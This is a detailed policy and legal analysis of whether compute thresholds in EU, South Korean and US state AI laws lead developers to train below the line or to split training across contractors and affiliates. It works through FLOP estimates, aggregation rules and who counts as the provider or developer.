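# Do compute thresholds in AI law push training below the line or into cloud and contractor chains?

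## Compute thresholds and the ways a developer could respond

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an AI model's developer takes on legal duties. The European Union, South Korea and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) now have one in law. The duties mostly concern risk management and disclosure, such as publishing a safety framework, reporting serious incidents and, in Illinois, paying for an outside audit. A developer has a good deal of control over whether it reaches the threshold. It could train a slightly smaller model, or spread the work over cloud providers, contractors and sister companies so that none of them seems to cross the line. There is little direct evidence so far on whether developers do either.

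### Training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how it turns input into output. The developer runs the model over a huge body of text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and corrects the parameters along the way. This takes arithmetic on floating-point numbers, the kind computers use for fractions. A single operation on these numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train the model.

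FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and people often confuse it with FLOP, the total number of operations. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a useful 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws from a Washington think tank, defines FLOPs as operations "per second". A threshold of 10^26 FLOP sets no time limit, so a slow cluster of chips can also reach it, but takes longer.

For language models a rule of thumb gives the total closely enough for most purposes:

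C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. To process one token, the model performs two operations per parameter: it multiplies by the parameter and adds the result to a running sum. Calculating the correction to each parameter takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations and assumes that the model uses every parameter to process every token.

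Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a good worked example because Meta published its parameter count (405 billion) and number of training tokens (15.6 trillion) in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Its training compute is C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and a bit over a third of the American threshold of 10^26.

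An outsider can also estimate the total from the hardware. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at its rated peak, and Meta got about 40% of that in practice, so the hours come to about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 15%, which is easily close enough to show which side of 10^25 the model falls on, but not to tell a model at 9.5 × 10^25 from one at 1.05 × 10^26, the distinction that matters if developers are aiming just below a threshold.

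The assumption about parameters can matter even more. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, and N counts only those. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of the European threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the threshold.

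### Why legislators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the usual case for compute thresholds. Training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, it is quantifiable, and outsiders can verify it. Regulators can also have the figure early, because a developer can use C ≈ 6ND to estimate compute from the planned N and D before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. The paper treats compute as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and warns against using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

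The other attraction of a high threshold is that it leaves small firms alone. No developer crosses 10^26 FLOP by accident, because the chips cost too much. In its findings for SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California legislature said it wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

SB 53 also directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year. The department must consider how well a developer can tell, before training, whether the law will cover it, and how well outsiders can check. Both criteria are sensible, but a developer who can tell in advance that a training run will cross the line can also redesign the run to stay below it. A legislator probably can't make the rule predictable enough to help developers comply without also making it easier to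 plan around.

Critics dispute the link between compute and capability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews this literature, including Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, meaning that more compute does not reliably bring more risk. Critics usually object that the threshold will catch the wrong models. The link also matters for avoidance, because the looser it is, the less capability a developer gives up by staying below the threshold.

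### The thresholds in law

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more compute than that. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but according to CSIS, the threshold remains the reference point for most state bills and served as a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. California's first attempt, SB 1047, paired the threshold with a test of $100 million in computing costs and would also have put duties on the operators of computing clusters. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The state laws that followed are less strict and put no duties on those operators.

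| Law | Threshold | Applies from | Added size test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | None | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against cyberattack |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, set by decree | 22 January 2026 | No revenue test for the safety duties | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life; run a system for handling safety incidents |
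| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | 1 January 2026 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, affiliates included, for the heavier duties | All frontier developers: transparency report at release, incident reports within 15 days. Large ones: published safety framework, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs |
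| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers |

The European line is softer than it looks in a table. Under Article 51, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, a model above 10^25 "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with "systemic risk". The European Commission can also place a model below the line in that class if its capabilities are equivalent. So a developer who stops at 9 × 10^24 escapes the presumption and no more than that. The article has applied since August 2025, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* notes. (A much lower line, 10^23, marks where the EU's basic documentation and copyright duties begin.)

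The Commission can also change the threshold, but it has been slow to do so. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, he wrote, but the Commission had not committed to one. In September, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

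The threshold is sharper in the three American states, where no official can designate a model that falls short of 10^26. It also applies to companies with less revenue than many summaries suggest. SB 53, for instance, has two tiers, although CSIS describes it as covering only developers with $500 million in revenue. A company below that figure that trains a model above 10^26 is still a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents.

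A smaller company is mainly spared the fines. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts California's penalty at up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE text, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both set penalties for large developers of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A smaller company that crosses 10^26 therefore takes on real duties with rather weak enforcement, so it has less reason to stay below the threshold.

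New York's governor signed RAISE in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois requirement for yearly third-party compliance audits as the first in the US. Congress has several bills pending but has passed none, and Connecticut has adopted a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

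### What a developer can do about a threshold

Developers can simply comply, which may well be the cheapest option for the biggest ones. According to SB 53's findings, the major companies already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. A developer can meet the transparency duty by putting the required information in its system card, the document that usually accompanies a new model. A company that already does both saves very little by shrinking a model. Illinois's audit requirement will raise the cost of compliance somewhat from 2028.

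The most obvious alternative is to train less, which under the formula means using fewer training tokens or fewer parameters. To bring Llama 3.1 405B under 10^25, Meta could have kept the model's size and stopped after about 4.1 trillion tokens, or kept all 15.6 trillion tokens and cut the model to about 107 billion parameters. Either change would have produced a weaker model. Meta did release a sibling with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts it at roughly 6.3 × 10^24, below the European threshold. The AI Act isn't needed to explain that model's size, since a 70-billion-parameter model is far cheaper to run and many customers want one. A model's position below a threshold is therefore weak evidence that its developer was avoiding the threshold, unless the ordinary reasons for building a model of that size have been ruled out.

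A more attractive option, if it works, is to reach the same capability with less compute that counts. Ansari passes on four techniques from work by Pistillo and Villalobos:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists, that is, training it further
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding a trained model into a bigger one, which saves starting from nothing
- spending more compute at inference, the stage when the finished model answers questions

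The last of these needs no extra training. A model can attempt a problem many times or reason at greater length before answering, and none of the thresholds in Ansari's survey counts that computation. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative, not measured, and surely varies a lot from task to task. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, belongs with these techniques. An earlier version of RAISE had a separate test for distilled models, which New York legislators removed.

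How much these techniques help a developer stay below a threshold depends on which compute the law counts. The three state laws, for example, count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) along with the original run. Developers would use these techniques even without thresholds, to save money or to sell a better product.

People who think about corporate structure worry that developers will divide the work between companies. Suppose one company trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and a second company, perhaps an affiliate under the same parent, adds another 5 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but each company performed less than 10^26 itself. Whether this keeps them below the threshold depends on the aggregation rule, which determines what linked activity is added together before the total is compared with the threshold. The state laws explicitly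 count affiliates' revenue together, but their wording on compute is more open to dispute.

Renting computing does not relieve a developer of its American duties, which attach to whoever trains the model, regardless of who owns the chips. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine interprets RAISE as excluding companies that only host, license or use models that others developed. On that reading, a cloud company takes on no duties by renting a cluster to a developer. Training abroad also does little to avoid RAISE, which covers any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", including one trained in a foreign data centre and sold in Manhattan.

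Renting can change who can see the total compute a project uses. If a developer spreads a project over several providers, each sees only its own share. This would matter a great deal under a know-your-customer rule, which requires a provider to identify its customers and sometimes to report what they do. SB 1047 contained such duties, but SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 do not.

Finally, a developer can keep the model out of a market. The European duties fall on whoever places a model on the EU market, so a developer that withholds a model from Europe avoids them but loses European sales. In California, withholding a model from customers delays the transparency report, which is due at deployment. A large developer must still maintain a safety framework and send the state its summaries of risks from internal use.

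### Avoidance, evasion and changes of label

Tax lawyers' distinction between avoidance and evasion is useful here. Avoidance means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that a duty does not apply, while evasion means hiding the facts that make it apply. A developer that plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP avoids the duty if it reads the statute and stops at 9 × 10^25, and evades it if it completes the run but records 9 × 10^25. A developer that openly leaves a stage of training out of the total, based on an aggressive reading of an unclear rule, falls between the two. If a court rejects that reading, the developer has broken the law without hiding anything.

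Lawful avoidance tends to leave public traces in the sizes of released models or in company filings. Developers who evade the law try to hide it, so evasion is more likely to be revealed by an auditor or an employee. A lack of evasion in public data is therefore very weak evidence that none is happening.

A developer can respond to a threshold by changing its training or by relabelling it. Stopping a run early is a real change because it produces a different model. Moving the last stage of training to an affiliate with the same staff, data and chips changes only the name on the paperwork. Real changes sacrifice capability or require engineering effort, while relabelling takes mostly lawyers' time, so one would expect developers to try relabelling first wherever the law allows it. The economist Joel Slemrod described a similar ordering in responses to US tax reform, where people changed the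 timing of transactions most readily, then their accounting, and their real activity least. His ordering is an analogy from tax, not direct evidence about AI developers.

Real changes in how a developer trains a model can be a problem, just as relabelling can. If a developer uses better methods to get the same dangerous capability out of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, its conduct has changed, but the public is no safer and the model is released with less scrutiny.

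### What would show a shift

A shift is conduct that differs from what the developer would have done without the rule. Nobody observes that alternative, so all evidence of a shift is indirect to some degree.

The best evidence would be a planning memo or sworn testimony showing that someone cut a training run, or set up a company, because of the threshold. One such document would prove that the response happens, but not how often.

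The statistical approach is to look for bunching. A fixed set of duties that begins at 10^26 creates a notch, a point where one more unit of compute causes a jump in compliance costs. If developers respond, there should be more models just below 10^26 than a smooth distribution would predict, and a gap just above. Economists find this pattern in tax returns, where they have millions of observations and exact figures. It is harder to detect among AI models because few are near 10^26 and estimates of their compute can be off by more than the width of the gap.

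The American laws will do little to fix this. The transparency report under SB 53 and RAISE covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of risk assessments, but no developer has to state training compute in the report. RAISE's disclosure statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts.

Comparisons across places and over time could provide limited evidence. Developers who sell in Europe face a threshold of 10^25 in addition to any American one, so a cluster of models just below 10^25 among them, but not among comparable developers who stay out of Europe, would suggest that the threshold had an effect. Comparing California with New York or Illinois would not help, because all three use 10^26. Before-and-after comparisons are difficult because that figure has been public since October 2023, more than two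 years before SB 53 took effect, and a developer expecting regulation could have adjusted early. The cleanest test would be a change in a threshold. If the Commission raised the European figure and a cluster of models moved up with it, chip prices and product strategy would be unlikely explanations.

Counting contracts is a nearly useless way to detect whether developers are splitting training runs or contracting them out to avoid a threshold, because AI developers rent computing and hire contractors anyway. An arrangement with no commercial purpose besides avoiding the rule would stand out. An example is a training run that stops just below the threshold and resumes on the same cluster under a company with no other business.

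Only developers who would otherwise have trained slightly above a threshold can show whether it pushes training below the line. Most developers are not in that position. One planning a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would have to cut it by four-fifths to get under the American threshold, which is a lot to give up for less paperwork, and one planning 10^24 is already well below it.

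## Which computation counts, and who answers for it

Dividing a training run between companies does not avoid a law's duties if the law adds the pieces back together, or if it holds the company that ordered the work responsible whoever carries it out. Whether this works therefore depends on which computation each law counts and how it defines who owes the duties. Europe has much more detailed rules on both than the American states, although most of the detail comes from guidelines that do not bind the courts.

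Two invented cases are useful for testing the wording. In case A, a company pays a contractor to train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on rented machines, then sells the model in Europe and the United States under its own name. In case B, a company takes an open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that another company trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, trains it with a further 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and sells the result. Both finished models are above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the seller in case A did no training, and neither company in case B performed 10^25 FLOP on its own.

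### Further training of an existing model

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identified four gaps in the rules for counting compute in Biden's executive order, the AI Act and the vetoed SB 1047. They wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines and before California and New York passed their current laws. They show what the wording of those earlier rules could have let a developer leave out of the total, but they name no developer who did.

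The simplest gap concerned fine-tuning. Suppose a developer has a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it for another 4 × 10^25. The executive order did not specify whether to add the two. SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model had already passed 10^26, so on this reading it would not have covered this model.

Pistillo and Villalobos did not want regulators to count every bit of fine-tuning. Most of it costs less than 1% of the original training, and it is everywhere: at the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The figure comes from a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs, in which a model's error on unseen text falls in proportion to C^(−0.15). They put random variation in that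 error at about 1%, so they took a fall of 2% as the smallest that anyone could confidently call an improvement. The ratio of new compute to old is then

C₂/C₁ = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

which means 14.4% more compute, rounded up to 15%. This is a reasonable way to find the smallest general improvement, but a poor guide to particular skills. Their own footnotes cite a technique that greatly improved performance on specific tasks for 0.1% to 1% of the original computing cost.

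California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA, sets no minimum. Its compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't lower the total by renaming the last stage of training.

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under the European Commission's interpretation in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. A model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the long first run on a huge body of data that gives the model its general abilities. Any later work on the model by the provider, or by somebody else on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, even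 after release. So a provider can't restart the count by releasing a half-trained model and calling the rest of the training a new version.

The Commission also expects the provider to estimate the total before the pre-training run starts, and to send a notification within two weeks if the estimate is above 10^25. A provider whose estimate is lower has to keep monitoring the total for as long as it develops the model.

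A related gap arose when developers expanded a trained model into a bigger one. The experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos review found savings of 20% to 76% compared with training the larger model from scratch. It was unclear whether the small model's training counted toward the larger model's total. The Commission has since said that a provider that merges existing weights (parameters), or uses them as a starting point, should include the compute that trained them. Even with that compute included, the expanded model may still be as capable as one that took far more, so Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower threshold for expanded models, 5 × 10^24 in Europe and 5 × 10^25 in America. Neither the Commission nor California adopted one.

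### What goes into the European total

The Commission's guidelines go well beyond fine-tuning.

| Providers should count | Providers need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
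| The training behind any weights they merge in or start from | Training the larger model from which they distil |
| | Training helper models, such as the reward models that score outputs during reinforcement learning |
| | Experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn |
| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, can add substantially to a new model's compute total. At two operations per parameter for each token, a developer that used Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of private training data would add about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of the European threshold. If the developer kept only one sample in ten, it would have to generate ten trillion tokens to get the same amount of data. That would add about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or four-fifths of the threshold, before the new model's own training began.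 The Commission does not count publicly accessible synthetic data, on the grounds that a developer may be unable to tell it from the rest of the internet.

Using less precise arithmetic doesn't help a provider stay below the threshold either, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The American definitions cover both integer and floating-point operations.

Under the Commission's rules, a provider's compute estimate should be accurate, in its best judgement, to within 30% of the figure it reports. A model with an honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The margin exists because compute is difficult to estimate, especially before training is complete. Providers must document their assumptions, so the margin does not entitle them to pick the lowest figure in the range. But it makes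 the threshold less exact for developers who would be tempted to stop just below it.

Providers above the threshold tell the European Commission how much compute they used, to two significant figures, and how they calculated it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of smaller general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and give it to the AI Office on request, although some open models are exempt.

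SB 53 has no equivalent of the European list. It doesn't specify whether "training" includes generating synthetic data or training a reward model, or how accurate an estimate has to be. The total for reinforcement learning presumably includes the attempts that the model generates and learns from, since they account for most of the computation, but even that is an inference from the wording. Two careful developers with identical projects could reach different totals, and near 10^26 operations they might disagree about whether the law covers them.

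### Distillation

A distilled model (the student) learns from a larger model (the teacher). If the law counts only the compute used to train the student, a developer could put most of the computation into the teacher and sell a capable student with a small counted total. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar techniques can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten.

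That estimate is probably too high as a general rule. Much of their evidence compares the sizes of teacher and student rather than the compute needed to reach the same performance. For example, Orca, a small model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, but this is a tenfold saving only if Orca is as good as ChatGPT. They also plot a direct comparison, in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. That would still bring a planned run of 2 × 10^26 below the American threshold.

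They suggested that legislators could either cover any student model whose teacher is above the threshold or set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models.

New York briefly adopted something close to the rule on teachers. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, and at that price $5 million buys roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The law would therefore have covered distilled models at about a twentieth of the ordinary threshold.

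The March 2026 amendment removed the distillation rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's definition for the amended Act has only the 10^26 test. RAISE does not take effect until January 2027, so no developer had to comply with the rule. Legislators may not have objected to the rule itself. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment brought New York's law closer to California's, which doesn't mention distillation, and replaced a compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue.

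A company that distils its own frontier model avoids only some of the duties in California's SB 53. It became a frontier developer when it began training the teacher, even if it never releases that model. Pistillo and Villalobos worried about such an "incognito" teacher, a model above the threshold that its developer keeps off the market. SB 53 addresses much of that worry, because a large developer's safety framework and its reports to the state must cover models it uses only internally. The student, trained with less than 10^26 operations, is not a frontier model, so the developer need not publish a transparency report when releasing it. A company that distils another developer's model takes on no duties under SB 53 unless its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

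In Europe, the student model's total includes the compute used by the teacher model to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. In the Llama example above, generating a trillion tokens took 8 × 10^23 FLOP, whereas training the 405-billion-parameter teacher took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Two passages in the guidelines are hard to reconcile when a provider distils its own model. In one, the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it treats all of a provider's later development as part of the same model. On that basis, a student would share its teacher's classification as a model with systemic risk. In the other, the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total, which would be pointless if they were the same model. The exclusion is more specific,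 so a provider would have a decent argument for relying on it, but the Commission has left itself room to disagree.

An incognito teacher model is also less hidden in Europe than Pistillo and Villalobos feared. The Commission treats a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. It is unclear whether training a student model for sale is such a process.

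### Computation spent on answering

The remaining gap is the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that developers follow the usual practice of increasing training data in proportion to the number of parameters, N. Training compute (C ≈ 6ND) then grows with the square of N, while the compute needed to produce a token grows only in proportion to N. By their figures, a model trained this way with 10^24 FLOP needs about 10^11 FLOP to produce a token. Increasing the compute used to answer by a factor of 100 to 1,000, for example by having the model make many attempts, usually gives the performance of a model with about 100 times the training compute. Beyond that the gains level off, except in mathematics and coding.

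They suggest converting this extra computation into an equivalent amount of training and adding it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that spends 10^15 on answers instead of 10^11 would count as a 10^26 model. (They describe the increase as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

The idea is hard to apply in practice because customers and developers can choose how much computation to use on each request, so the same weights could be above the threshold on a difficult task and below it on an easy one. The developer would not know before training whether the law would apply. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves point out that the extra computation makes every answer more expensive, which limits how widely a developer would use it, and that a conversion rule for mathematics and coding could require regulators to watch hundreds of models.

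None of the later rules adopts a conversion. SB 53 counts the original run and later modifications. The Commission counts computation spent generating outputs only when those outputs become private training data. Even Erben and colleagues' framework for updating the European threshold, which Ansari calls the most technically detailed defence of such thresholds, covers only training. A developer that relies on longer or repeated answers is therefore acting lawfully and openly. In Europe the Commission could still designate the model because of its capabilities, but the American rules provide no such route.

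### Who is the provider in Europe

Under the AI Act, a provider is a person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The words "has one developed" are the main obstacle to avoiding provider status by contracting out development. Under the Commission's guidelines, if one company has another develop a model on its behalf and then places it on the market, the first company is the provider. Uploading a model to somebody else's website doesn't make the host the provider. When a consortium has several organisations develop a model for it, the provider is usually the coordinator, but may be the consortium itself.

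If a developer makes a model on its own initiative and supplies the finished weights to a customer in the EU, the developer has placed the model on the market and is its provider. A customer who builds the model into a product may have duties for that product, but not for the model. If the sale happens outside the EU and the buyer later brings a product containing the model into the EU, the developer is still the provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use there, in which case the duties pass to the buyer. The two companies have little opportunity to shift responsibility to each other, because the rule always assigns it to one of them.

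Commissioning a model could become hard to distinguish from buying one. For example, a contractor might start work on its own account, with an informal understanding that a particular client will take the result. The Commission says it will assess such arrangements case by case, and presumably it would look at who set the specifications and who paid.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the AI Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible when a company modifies somebody else's model, or how much modification creates a new one. The Commission filled the gap with a rule that the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute on a bigger model, and because it did not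 want to discourage people from modifying small models.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, it should compare its own training compute with a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it isn't. A modifier that becomes a provider only has to document its own changes and data. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to be one too, and the modifier also takes on the heavier duties.

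The one-third rule applies only to a company that is independent of the original provider and not acting on its behalf. A sister company that performs the last 20% of training for the provider is therefore not a modifier below the one-third threshold, and its compute counts toward the total for the provider's own model. However, the Commission does not define "on behalf of" within a corporate group, and its guidelines do not presume that affiliates act for one another. The Commission does suggest that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made a modification, which would make it hard for a group to present a company as independent if the parent held the weights throughout.

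The one-third rule leaves a gap when the companies really are independent. Suppose a firm takes an unrelated company's model, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and adds 2 × 10^24. The total is now above 10^25, but the firm is not a provider under the rule because it added only 22% of the original compute. The original developer isn't responsible for the firm's changes either. A 15% rule, of the kind Pistillo and Villalobos wanted for the United States, would have counted the addition. The Commission's FAQ presents one-third as the test, but in the guidelines it is only an indicator of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that a smaller modification also made the firm a provider. The guidelines don't address successive modifications by different firms.

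The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* has less authority than the AI Act. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding, though they will guide enforcement, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can also revise them fairly easily. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a draft from earlier that year suggested 10^22 FLOP as the point at which a model counts as general-purpose, and the final version raised it to 10^23.

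### Who is the developer in America

SB 53 has no counterpart to the phrase "has one developed". It defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10^26 test. Both parts of the definition are hard to apply when more than one company is involved.

"Initiated" is probably there mainly to cover a developer partway through a run, so that the duties apply before training finishes. The reference to intent likewise covers a developer from the start if it plans to reach 10^26, even if it trains in stages. A company that orders a model from a contractor can also be said to have initiated its training and used the computing power it paid for. That reading is sensible, but a company that wanted to avoid the duties could reply that it bought a service and that the contractor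 did the training.

The words "the person has used" are harder to apply when a company builds on an existing model. SB 53 counts the original run towards the model's total, so a model that reaches 1.2 × 10^26 operations in two stages is a frontier model. It is less clear whether anyone is its frontier developer if different companies performed the two stages and neither used 10^26 itself.

A regulator could argue that a company which starts from existing weights must count the computing used to train them, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original training run. But a start-up that spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open model above 10^26 would then become a frontier developer, although the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. Counting only the computing that a company itself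 used is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words and spares the start-up, but it leaves no one responsible for the two-stage model. The Commission dealt with the same conflict through the one-third rule, and California has no comparable rule.

Affiliates don't resolve this. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person controlling, controlled by or under common control with another, directly or through intermediaries. It uses the term only to add up revenue. Putting a whole training run into a small subsidiary therefore achieves little, because the subsidiary is still a frontier developer and the group's revenue decides whether it is a large one. Dividing the run between two subsidiaries is more uncertain. A defendant would say that the legislature knew how to combine affiliates, did so for revenue, and chose not to for compute. The state could answer that a parent which plans and pays for both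 stages has itself initiated the training and used the computing, with its subsidiaries as agents. If the same staff completed the run on the same machines, the state would seem to have the better argument, though SB 53 could easily have been clearer. (Several older areas of regulation have explicit aggregation rules for linked firms.)

A buyer who only uses finished weights has no developer duties under SB 53, because it trained nothing. New York is more explicit about this, with an exclusion that Davis Wright Tremaine describes as covering companies that "only" use or host other developers' models. The word "only" suggests that a company that also retrains the model can't rely on this exclusion. To count as a frontier developer, that company would still have to meet the definition, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* summarises as a person who has trained a frontier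 model.

### Case A: a model trained to order

In Europe, the company in case A is clearly the provider, because it had the model developed and sells it under its own name. The contractor and the owner of the machines are not providers. The model is presumed to pose systemic risk because it took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold. The only effect of contracting out is that the provider depends on the contractor's records for its compute estimate, so it would be wise for the contract to guarantee access to them.

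The company has a lawful way to escape the heavier duties without restructuring anything. When it notifies the Commission, it can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission accepts that this level will rise over time, and it will consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold. An unremarkable model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP might qualify, at a fraction of the cost of redesigning the training run. But the company bears the burden of proof, and the duties still apply while the Commission decides. Safety measures are not grounds for exemption, because the Commission believes a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks after the company has reduced them.

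In America and South Korea, case A triggers no duties under the compute threshold, because 3 × 10^25 FLOP is less than a third of it. The wording of the laws matters only for a larger model, so suppose the contractor trains one with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The contractor is then a frontier developer in California on any reading, because it trained the model and used the computing power. The client is probably one too, because it initiated the training, but the law is unsettled on this point. If only the contractor is a frontier developer, only the revenue of the contractor and its affiliates counts towards the $500 million test, and a client does not become an affiliate just by signing a contract. In that case, a very large company could end up with a frontier model for which nobody has to publish a safety framework.

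Oddly, SB 53 also seems to require a contractor that trains a model for a client to publish a transparency report, including the model's intended uses, about a product that another company will sell. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Sending unfinished weights to a contractor for more training is therefore not deployment, but delivering the finished weights to a client appears to be.

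The client's position is at least as uncertain in New York. The client does more than license or host the model, but it could claim that the model was "developed by others", in Davis Wright Tremaine's words. Because New York amended RAISE to bring it closer to SB 53, a court there might well consider how California resolves the question.

### Case B: an open model with more training

In case B, the firm adds 9 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10^24. One third of the original compute is 10^24 FLOP, so the firm has used nine times the one-third threshold and is the provider of the new model. The company that released the open model remains responsible for the original version, which falls between the 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP thresholds, but not for the firm's new model.

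The new model's classification depends on whether the borrowed training counts. The total is 9 × 10^24 without that training, just below the European threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 with it. Under the Commission's rule on existing weights, the firm should include the compute used to train the weights it started from. The model is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk, and the firm must notify the Commission, probably before it begins training, since it can calculate the total in advance.

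The firm has some basis for an argument, because the part of the guidelines on modifiers that become providers of models with systemic risk covers only cases where the original model was already in that class, and here it was not. But the AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used to train the model, without limiting it to the current provider's share. The firm would need to persuade the Court of Justice that the Commission had misread the Act, and its chances look poor.

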